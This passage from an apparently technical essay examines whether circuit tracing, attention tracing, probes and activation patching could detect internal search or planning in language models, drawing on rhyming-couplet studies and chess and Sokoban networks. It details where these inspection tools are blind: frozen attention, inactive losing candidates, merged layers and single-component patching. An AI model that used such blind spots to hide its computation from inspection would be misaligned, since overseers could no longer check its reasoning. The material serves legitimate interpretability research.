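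| About a quarter | Prompts that gave satisfying insight | Estimate by Lindsey and colleagues |

The two reconstruction errors cover only MLP outputs, so they can't be compared directly with the unexplained variance of a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs whole activations. Haiku's error is nearly twice as large as the small model's, even though its transcoder has three times as many features. If that pattern continues, the error could be even larger for today's biggest models, unless developers train much bigger or better transcoders.

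The 50% agreement figure excludes tokens that the model predicts with high confidence. These are the easy cases, so agreement on all text would presumably be higher. But the test doesn't focus on problems that take many steps, where errors have more chances to accumulate.

The difference between completeness and the replacement score matters more for search. Completeness counts each node whose inputs are mostly features, while the replacement score requires an unbroken path back to the prompt, so the two can diverge as paths get longer. If every node on a path gets 80% of its input from traceable sources, 64% of the influence can be traced back two steps, 33% five steps and 11% ten. On the example prompt, transcoders that each imitate only one layer had almost the same completeness as the cross-layer version (0.78 against 0.80) but a replacement score of 0.37, probably because their paths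 are longer.

Pruning the graph removes more of the computation. For a prompt about another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning setting reduced it to 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a harsher setting reduced it to 27 nodes and 0.58. The algorithm keeps the nodes that influenced the output most, so it would tend to delete a calculation that ran but had little effect on the final choice.

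Tracing gave insight on a quarter of prompts, which is the closest available estimate of the probability that it would reveal a search. The estimate is poor because prompts that trigger search are unlikely to be typical. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists cases where the method fails, including long internal chains of reasoning, prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, obscure or unusual subjects, and answers that depend on reasoning spread over many output tokens. A hard planning problem would probably have at least one of these properties and could easily have all four.

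In one extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, and it refused. They couldn't trace what had activated the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. An unfamiliar puzzle might also produce a graph with mostly error nodes.

Analysis is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours. At that rate, analyzing the roughly 3,000 random prompts needed to catch a search that runs on one prompt in a thousand would take at least 3,000 hours.

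### Attention patterns taken as given

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from each token in proportion to that weight. Circuit tracing freezes these weights, so its graph can show what information the head moved but not why.

Haiku completes *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt* with *Sally*. In the attribution graph, edges run directly from features on the first *Sally* to the output. This shows that the model wrote *Sally* because *Sally* appeared earlier, but not how it found the right word to copy. Earlier research on small transformers had explained that step. An induction head attends to *Sally* because the word before it, *Aunt*, matches the current one. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method is arguably a step backwards in this respect.

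When asked in what year World War II ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), Haiku answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on tokens following *(b)*, but did not show why the model chose B over the other two options.

Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are essentially useless on many prompts where attention is central to the computation. They chose case studies that avoid this problem. That was reasonable for demonstrating a method, but it means their published graphs come disproportionately from prompts where the model did not make its main choice through attention.

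A search could well make its main choice through attention. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 4, 3 and 1 become weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If a network stored three candidates at three tokens and the scores reflected their quality, the head would compare them and mostly copy the best one. A graph that holds attention weights fixed would show information arriving from the winning token, just as it would if the network had simply copied a word.

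In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial repair. The score that a head gives to token $k$ when it reads from token $q$ is a product of the activations at the two tokens. If sparse autoencoders write those activations as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}(q,k)=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\; d_i^{\top}W d_j+\text{terms for bias and error}.$$

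Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature strengths at the two tokens, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions, and $W$ is the head's weight matrix. The researchers list the largest terms to see which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. With a hundred active features at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of tokens.

They also had to find out which heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they placed features at every layer to make each edge span only one layer. The disadvantage is that effects through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

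In the *Aunt Sally* example, the researchers found that the important heads attend more to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they hid the *name of an aunt or uncle* feature from those heads, the model stopped repeating *Sally* and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate, as in the hydra effect.

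The multiple-choice result is more relevant. The heads that carried the answer attended to tokens with a *correct answer* feature. When the researchers suppressed that feature on option B and added it to A or C, the model's answer shifted. This is close to the test for internal search, since there were several candidates and changing only a measure of their quality changed the choice. The search is very small, because the prompt supplied the three options and choosing one takes about 1.6 bits. The network may also have scored each option separately by association. Even so, the improved method found a selection among candidates that the original graph for this prompt had missed.

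The *correct answer* feature labeled 1945 as the best candidate, but the improved method still couldn't show how the model calculated that label. The feature seemed to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, although error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

Kamath and colleagues also found heads that check statements. Asked to say yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, Haiku didn't appear to work out the colour first and then compare it. Some heads attended to *banana* when the stated colour matched, and others when it didn't. Changing *yellow* to *red* in the input to these heads was enough to turn the answer from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished *18+5=23* from *18+6=23*. A mechanism that checks both colours and sums is one component that a general-purpose search would need, and the original graphs left out the part of the computation that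 contained it. However, the experiments only showed it checking claims in the prompt, not candidates that the network had generated.

The method still doesn't fully explain how tokens compete for attention. It explains each attention score separately, but the weight on a token depends on all the scores. To explain why a head attended to one candidate, a researcher may need to know why it didn't attend to another. The researcher can find this out, but only by hand. Kamath and colleagues call their improvement qualitative and don't report how many more prompts it explains.

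*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies the features behind attention scores in two well-studied cases and can measure how much of a score those features leave unexplained. Routinely reporting the unexplained portion would give attention tracing the coverage figure it lacks. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to make its attention sparse, then draws attribution graphs of the result. These graphs may be easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which might have lost or changed a search that was in the original.

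Frozen attention also remains common. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, published in August 2026, treats attention as constant in its graphs, which it builds with the open-source library *circuit-tracer*. Anthropic supported the library's development, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, have replicated and extended the original work. Wide use makes positive findings more reliable, but it adds much less support to null results, because groups that freeze attention all leave out how the model computes its attention patterns.

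### Candidates that lose

A search has to reject candidates as well as choose one. Attribution graphs show rejection poorly because they include only active features. The *circuit-tracer* library likewise computes effects only for features with non-zero strength.

Suppose a network first represents *accountant* and *bookkeeper* as candidates, and a later feature represents *bookkeeper* still being a candidate. This later feature receives +2.0 from the earlier *bookkeeper* feature and −2.3 from a comparison that *bookkeeper* lost. Its total input is −0.3, so it stays inactive and doesn't appear in the graph, and neither does the edge that carried the rejection. The earlier *bookkeeper* feature was active, but it now has few paths to the output, so pruning may remove it too. The graph would then show a path from *firm* and *books* to *accountant* that looks like plain association.

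Lindsey and colleagues found a case of suppression when they studied how Haiku handles unfamiliar names. The model has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when a user asks a question. It suppresses them and answers *basketball* when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it leaves them active and apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing the two prompts. They could add the missing features to the graph for the Jordan prompt because they had seen them active in the graph for the Batkin prompt.

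Someone looking for search could do the same with pairs of prompts on which different candidates win. But they would need a good guess about what the candidates are, and attribution graphs are attractive mainly because they don't require one. Looking through all the inactive features is impractical, because Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features and only about 235 are active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues suggest listing the features that would become active if one other feature were disabled. That list would include *bookkeeper* in the example, but not a candidate that several features had suppressed together.

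Circuit tracing does show rival candidates when they stay active. In a medical example, Haiku had to choose one question to ask a pregnant patient. The model's features indicated two possible diagnoses, preeclampsia and a disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the leading diagnosis, the model switched to a question that would help test for the other.

A second medical example shows how hard such graphs are to interpret. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the graph included features for both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to tell the two conditions apart. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model chose the question for that reason or because both diagnoses promoted a symptom associated with them.

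### Several steps drawn as one

Models often strengthen the same information repeatedly across layers. Cross-layer transcoders let one feature write to many layers, which shortens the graph instead of showing each repetition. For the analogy *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven *Copenhagen* features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features at layer 1.

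The simplification can also remove real steps. In the single-layer version, *Copenhagen* features activated a *Denmark* feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over several layers, but this interaction doesn't appear in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

A network that searched in several rounds would have to repeat the comparison at successive layers, and a cross-layer transcoder tends to merge repeated, similar computations. Its sparsity penalty favours one feature that writes to layers 8, 12 and 16 over three features that are each active at one layer. A comparison of two candidates is particularly easy to merge, because a single feature can become active whenever *accountant* fits better than *bookkeeper* by some margin, however many steps the network takes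 to determine this.

This merging can only happen when a simple rule predicts the search's outcome from information at the early layer. If later rounds of the search depend on results the network hasn't yet computed, an early feature can't imitate them, and the transcoder must either learn more features at later layers or leave a large error. Merging is therefore more likely to hide shallow searches with predictable results than deep ones, which are more likely to end up in the error nodes.

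Researchers can check whether a graph has left out any steps by redrawing it with single-layer transcoders, which would show the longer paths. But on the one prompt with published scores for both methods, much less of the influence in the single-layer graph traced back to the input.

### Testing a suspected search

A researcher who suspected a search would next change a candidate's score and predict the effect several layers later. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their replacement model predicts such effects. They disturbed one layer of the 18-layer model, made the matching change in the replacement, and compared the results. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the squared error was already about 40%, and the differences grew considerably over further layers.

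Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better, but they predicted the direction of an effect slightly less accurately, and their errors in its size grew more over many layers. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling factors partly cause the errors in size. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a transcoder captures how the model would respond if a candidate's score were different.

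Agreement between a graph and an experiment can also be weaker evidence than it looks. The experiments keep attention frozen, and the usual procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Under these conditions, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly certain to match the graph. It is more informative to test whether the effect continues through further features to the output, and sometimes it doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues expected that activating *unknown name* features would make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, but it didn't. They say such failures were uncommon.

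These errors make it harder to confirm the details of a search than to notice signs of one. If changing a score in the original model reverses its answer, that is evidence about the original model even if the replacement is poor. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as their most important check. But a researcher who changed the right feature and saw little effect might wrongly abandon the idea that the model searches, particularly if frozen attention had prevented the network from switching to another candidate.

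All of these problems could occur in a single search. Suppose a network stores *accountant*, *bookkeeper* and *auditor* at different tokens, drops *bookkeeper* after one comparison and *auditor* after another, and then writes *an accountant*. Attention might make the comparisons, the losing candidates might become inactive, and the transcoder might merge the two rounds into one. The researcher would see a short path from *books* to *accountant*. An experiment on that path would succeed because the path is real, and the researcher would take the graph for a well-tested example of a heuristic. A search between two candidates that both stayed active at one token would be much easier to find.

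### From one graph to a claim about the model

Each graph describes one output token on one prompt, so researchers who found a search would still have to recognise it in graphs of very different prompts before calling it general-purpose. In a simple version of this check, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with *during* and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of sharing they find between prompts as a lower bound.

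Connections that hold across all prompts would be more useful, and a transcoder provides weights between every pair of features. But many of the largest weights link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Researchers can filter these out by checking which features occur together, but this also discards cases where one feature reliably prevents another from activating, which is how a network might reject a candidate. The weights also leave out attention.

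Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", meaning evidence that particular mechanisms operate on particular prompts. They say the examples are "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. Other mechanisms may be at work even on the prompts they studied. They conclude that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with their methods would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking the model safe.

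The same reasoning applies to search. If tracing's chance of revealing a search that was present equaled the 25% share of prompts on which it gave insight, a null result would lower the probability of search from a prior of 30% to about 24%. If the chance were 5%, because search mostly runs on prompts where tracing fails, the probability would fall only to about 29%.

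## Four studies of planning in rhyming couplets

Four groups have looked for planning in how language models write the second line of a rhyming couplet. One concluded that planning is universal among language models, and another that models seldom plan far ahead. The task is nearly the same in all four studies, so the difference must come from the models, the tools or what the researchers counted as a plan.

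The second line of a couplet must make sense and rhyme with the first. A model could improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyming word only near the end, or it could plan, choosing the rhyming word early and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku but found evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues, in *What's the plan?*, then steered 23 open models, counting the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model separately. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in the Qwen-3 family. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used only probes and activation patching, which take little enough compute to run on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

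| Study | Models | Main tools | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs, steering on features | Selected poems, plus 25 random ones for one test | Features for planned words in about half of the poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Steering with average differences between activations | 1,050 first lines from 10 rhyme families | Planning in every model |
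| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6B to 14B | Attribution graphs, steering on features | 985 first lines, up to 100 graphs per model | Rhyme features control the ending but seldom shape the words before it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Probes, activation patching | 1,200 couplets for probes, 5 pairs of prompts for patching | A rhyme plan that the model uses at the line break, in Gemma-3-27B only |

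### Planned words in half of the poems

Given the first line *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, Haiku wrote *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. The attribution graph for *rabbit* led back to the line break. Features there represented the sound that the ending had to match, and they activated features for two possible endings, *rabbit* and *habit*, before Haiku began the second line.

These features also affected the words in between. In the graph for the word *like*, the *rabbit* features promoted features for making comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed *rabbit*, Haiku changed the middle of the line to lead up to *habit*. They also steered away from both words and towards *green* at each token in turn, which changed the ending only when they steered at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting *rabbit* or *green* made Haiku end the line with the injected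 word 70% of the time.

They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They say this may be because Haiku doesn't always plan, or because the cross-layer transcoder has no features for some of the words Haiku plans.

These explanations imply very different things about the method. Suppose that Haiku plans in a share $q$ of poems, and that the method detects a plan with probability $s$ when there is one and never reports a plan falsely. Then $qs=0.5$, so the sensitivity $s$ is 50% if Haiku always plans and 100% if it plans only half the time. For a poem in which the researchers found nothing, the probability that Haiku planned anyway is

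$$\frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}=2q-1.$$

If Haiku plans in three-quarters of poems, half of the null results are wrong. The 70% success rate doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because it measures how often Haiku follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes its own.

For the poems without planned-word features, a researcher could skip the dictionary, replace the whole activation at the line break with one from a different poem, and see whether the rhyme changes. If it does, the activations must contain information that the dictionary missed. Outside researchers can't do this with Haiku because its weights are private, but they can do it with open models.

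### Different meanings of "planning"

For each pair of rhyme families, such as *-ing* and *-ight*, Maar and colleagues averaged a model's activations at one token over 85 first lines from each family. They subtracted one average from the other, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to the activation at a single layer and token while the model completed new lines. When they did this at the last word of the first line, every model used the new rhyme more often, and nearly all used it about as often as they normally rhyme correctly. This result is a large part of their case that planning is universal.

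But the last word of the first line is also the word the model has to rhyme with. Changing the activation there might just change which word the model later retrieves to rhyme with, in which case a model that improvised would respond in the same way. One of Ma and Rui's successful patches replaced *dark* with *night* in the earliest layer, which is not very different from editing the prompt.

The line break is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so any information about rhyme in its activation must have come from elsewhere. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break in all layers at once, the second line ended in the inserted rhyme in 67% of samples for Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% for each of the other 13 models. The figures for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B were 1% and 2%, although the same replacement at the last word changed the rhyme about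 three-quarters of the time.

The two groups largely measured the same thing, even though "universal" and "only in Gemma-3-27B" sound contradictory. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui tested no Gemma 2 models. The groups agree about which tokens matter in the models they both tested, but they differ over whether an effect at the last word is enough to call something a plan.

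The studies also differ in whether the plan is for a sound or a word. The Haiku study found features for *rabbit* itself, whereas most of the evidence from open models concerns rhyme families. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer one couplet towards *night* instead of *light*, or the reverse, the chance of getting the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a rhyme family worked better. Maar and colleagues suspect that planning for specific words emerges in larger models. The difference matters for the question of search because a network that represents only *-ight* has stored a constraint on the answer and may not yet have any candidates to compare.

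In backward planning, the planned ending shapes the words before it. The groups differ in how much weight they give this part of latent planning. Hanna and Ameisen found plenty of forward planning in couplets, in which representations cause the ending, but they don't count forward planning alone as latent planning.

### Conflicting measurements

Different definitions of planning don't fully explain why the studies' results differ. Maar and colleagues report successful backward planning in all their models, including Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen used different tests and found little sign of it when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets.

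Maar and colleagues took couplets whose second line a model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and asked the model to finish what remained. For example, *And stood for years, enduring every* originally ended in *trick*. If the model had written the line to lead up to its rhyme, it should tend to pick a word from the right rhyme family even without the first line. In all models, the right family came up more often than the other families did by chance. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

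Hanna and Ameisen instead changed individual features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the strengths of the original rhyme's features by −3 and those of another rhyme's features by 7. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. They also removed the last word from the steered second line and from the original one, and had the model finish each while still steering it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words written under steering did not seem to make the new rhyme more likely.

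This second test is probably less sensitive. The steering still pushes the model towards the new rhyme when it finishes the line, which could hide a modest contribution from the preceding words. The deletion test removes that push, but a model could pass it with very little planning. If the model looks up the rhyme near the end of the line and then writes *in the* before *night*, the fragment will favour *night* even though the model had not selected an ending when the line began.

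There is some evidence that Qwen-3 plans a few words ahead. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word that were active slightly before the model wrote it, often in phrases such as *in the night*. They also used such features to steer models that were continuing simple children's stories. In about 10% of its outputs, the 14-billion-parameter model used the chosen word, adapted the words before it and remained coherent. Both groups could therefore be right if Qwen-3 plans the last few words of a line but not the whole line. Running the deletion test on lines produced with feature-based steering would help settle this.

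Hanna and Ameisen also worked out how the larger Qwen-3 models find a rhyme without planning the line. Features that detect that a line is about to end make the model attend to the end of the first line, and attention brings the rhyming sound forward from there. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the second line, models larger than 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed the features that mark the end of the first line, those models rhymed less than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. This is better evidence of improvisation than a failed search for planning would be, because it identifies a mechanism that produces the rhyme without planning.

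Still, the feature-based method could have missed part of a plan. The rule for identifying rhyme features found only a moderate share of them, and each transcoder leaves some of the activation unexplained. A smaller experiment suggests that such gaps matter. Chinese nouns take measure words, which work like *loaf* in *a loaf of bread*, and the model must write the measure word before the noun. On ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. This produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, but the effect was about half as large when they stopped later features from responding. Much of the effect therefore passed through intermediate steps between the planned noun and the output. The graphs often had no feature for the particular measure word, so the transcoders had probably missed some of those steps.

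Probing can lead to the opposite mistake. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word a model would write, on average about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, top-five accuracy was higher for probes at the line break than for probes at the first token of the second line. For Gemma-3, this gap grew steadily from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

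The rhyme was readable at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though patching had almost no effect. Attention may have copied the sound there without later layers using it. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mismatch when models had to introduce an animal in the next sentence of a story. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at one token predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. But in every model they tested, copying every layer's activation at that token from another prompt produced the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. The calculations for null results are based on the assumption that false alarms don't happen, which would be wrong for a study that treated readable information as a working plan.

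### Growth with model size

Models improve most clearly with scale at choosing between *a* and *an*. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects whose names required *a* or *an*. The two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose *a*. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes chose *an* when it was correct, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time.

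The smaller models failed even though they could find the answer. In a similar test with subtraction, they wrote sentences such as *there are 1 dog*, with the right number after the wrong verb. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had some of the necessary planning features. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features fivefold in cases where the models had failed, they became much more likely to write *an*.

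Planning over a whole line seems to develop later. Maar and colleagues found that planning scores generally rose with model size and instruction tuning, with some evidence of planning even at 1 billion parameters. The use of the line break appeared much more abruptly. When Ma and Rui replaced the line break's activations in all layers, the inserted rhyme appeared in 1% of samples for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, none for the 4- and 12-billion-parameter models, and 67% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

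A team that examined only the 12-billion-parameter model could have correctly reported that it didn't use a plan at the line break, then wrongly assumed the same of the next larger model. The results show how the first condition for finding search can fail, because the team would have studied the wrong model. But size alone doesn't produce the mechanism, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of that larger model and doesn't appear to have it. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is architecture or training.

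Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after they have exhausted simpler ways to improve their predictions. They add that ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage planning. If a model fails to predict *an* in preparation for *accountant*, the training text still includes *an* before the model has to predict the next word. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, which could create more pressure to plan. Couplet results from small pretrained models may therefore underestimate planning in models trained on long tasks.

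### Five attention heads

After finding that Gemma-3-27B used the line break, Ma and Rui investigated how the rhyme got there. In early layers, changing the activation at the last word redirected the rhyme, but changing the activation at the line break did not. Around layer 30, this reversed. Replacing the whole activation at the line break in layer 33 alone produced the inserted rhyme in 63% of samples, the highest rate for any single layer. Something must have carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and attention heads were the obvious candidates.

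They first took one attention head at a time, in layers 27 to 45, and replaced its output at the line break with its output from a prompt that had a different rhyme. None of these replacements had a measurable effect. From this result alone, a researcher might have concluded that attention heads didn't carry the rhyme, or that the line break didn't matter.

Ma and Rui knew it did matter, because replacing the whole activation had worked. They ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word, then replaced several at once. The top three gave almost all their attention to that word, with weights of 0.95 to 0.99, but replacing all three together still had almost no effect. When they replaced the top five, the inserted rhyme appeared in 46% of samples, about three-quarters of the 63% reference.

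In a stricter version, they changed only the activation at the last word, recorded each head's resulting output at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This isolates the route from the last word through the heads to the line break. The five heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, or 90% of the reference. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did heads selected for attending to the comma.

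Patching heads one at a time therefore gave a false negative, and its sensitivity to this mechanism was close to zero. A toy model can reproduce the failure. Suppose that each head adds votes for the rhyme in its input, that the first three heads have one vote each and the other two have two each, and that later layers use the rhyme with the most votes. Changing any one head leaves at least five of the seven votes with the original rhyme, and changing the first three leaves four, so the original rhyme still has a majority. Changing all five moves every vote. The real heads may not work like this, but the example shows how every part can contribute without any one being decisive.

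In this toy model, changing the two stronger heads alone would also flip the result. Ma and Rui added heads in order of attention, so their experiment doesn't establish that all five are needed. Testing every combination is unrealistic, because with roughly 30 heads in each of the 19 layers, there are hundreds of billions of possible sets of five. Ranking heads by attention made the problem manageable, but it required knowing which two tokens to connect. Someone looking for a comparison between unnamed plans couldn't rank heads this way.

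Removing information can hide a mechanism in the same way. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to only the line break or only the last word, the model could still rhyme and plan well. It failed to complete the rhyme well only when they blocked both. A researcher who blocked just the line break might have thought it unimportant, even though inserting a different rhyme there changes most of the endings.

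The size of the false negative is uncertain. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and their 95% interval for the 63% reference runs from 48% to 78%, so the difference between 46% and 57% could easily be noise. They caution that the activation at the line break might affect generation only when an experimenter inserts something there. We also can't infer from one case how often testing single components misses a mechanism. In four examples from Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that just two heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next words, so a less exhaustive search would have succeeded there.

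### From two candidates to search

The *rabbit* and *habit* example is the closest to internal search in the couplet experiments, because Haiku represented both words as possible endings before it wrote one. But suppressing *rabbit* only removes a candidate, and association alone could explain why Haiku then wrote *habit*, as it could for *glow* and *crow*.

Even if a model did compare two rhymes, that would be far from general-purpose search, and the evidence so far suggests that planning mechanisms are specialised. The two heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Maar and colleagues found that a different head is particularly important for that task. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and they think models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, learning the common and useful cases first.

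These observations are some evidence against general-purpose search in these models, but they mostly describe how information about a planned word reaches where the model uses it. Two tasks could use different attention heads to deliver candidates to the same comparison. In Gemma 2 9B, MLP blocks in layers 30 to 39 turn the delivered rhyme into predictions of particular words, and late MLP blocks also contribute much to question answering. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether any of those blocks compare candidates, and whether the same ones do so for both tasks.

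## Networks in which learned planning was found

Researchers can more easily check whether a network compares plans when it plays chess or solves box-pushing puzzles than when it writes poetry, because they can list the legal moves and work out which ones are good. They have found learned planning in several networks trained on such problems, and in one they have traced how the network chooses between two plans. These networks can serve as positive controls, which are systems used to test a method because they are known to contain what it is meant to find.

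### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a conventional search program, which explores where they lead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which has to choose a move in a single forward pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. Without the search program, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess. The researchers wanted to know whether it plays so well because it has learned to look ahead or because it has learned many rules about what good positions look like.

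The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and the researchers guessed that it would store information about a future move on the squares involved in that move. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each of which comes with the best line of play for both sides, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not, because these were the least likely to be solvable with simple rules. In each puzzle, the first move is the network's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's follow-up.

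For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then replaced the activation for one square at one layer with its value from the changed board. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 unrelated squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

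Attention heads in the chess network seem to compute what the third move would achieve and carry the result back to the first. The network has 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's landing square, the log odds of the network's top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Another head, in layer 12, often carries information from that square to the first move's landing square. Setting one of this head's attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe on the network predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network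 with random weights.

All of these findings concern one line of play. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such a comparison in 609 puzzles with two good lines, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. The layer-12 head also carried information back along each line separately.

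This shows that the network represents both lines, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them internally. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so weakening one first move strengthens the others even if the network scores each move separately. Scoring moves separately could still be part of a search, since a conventional chess program also does this and then plays the best move. But it counts as search only if each score depends on where the move leads, and the effect of the third move suggests that it does. Cruz cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching, however.

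The results also depend on the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. When all three moves land on different squares, replacing any one head has little effect. The filtering had raised the share of same-square puzzles from 47% to 83%. With a different selection, patching one head at a time might have found very little, as it did for rhymes in Gemma-3-27B.

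### Right answers that the network discards

Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that the network failed to solve, because they had no reason to expect it to represent the best line in those. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the failed puzzles. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's output stage to an intermediate layer to show what move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, this showed the winning move at an intermediate layer, but the final layer produced a different move.

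They collected 8,648 such puzzles, repeated the earlier experiments on them, and found that the look-ahead still worked. Zeroing the same attention weight again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The late layers seem to override the winning move because they are biased towards safe play, and 87% of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from this bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also ran the search procedure that generates the network's training data. On average it put 93% of its weight on the correct move, so training would have rewarded that move if these positions had come up.

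This affects the choice of models and prompts to examine. People may reasonably take a language model's failure on a planning problem as evidence that it doesn't plan internally, and leave that problem out of further study. The same reasoning would have been wrong thousands of times in Leela.

None of these studies explains the whole mechanism. Jenner and colleagues say they lack a good understanding of the exact algorithm, and no one has measured what share of the network's play depends on look-ahead. All of the Jenner team's experiments took about a day on a fast graphics processor, so computing power wasn't the obstacle.

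### A network that pushes boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid with walls. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play Sokoban. A recurrent network keeps a memory and runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more successive steps of computation than a single forward pass of a transformer with as many layers.

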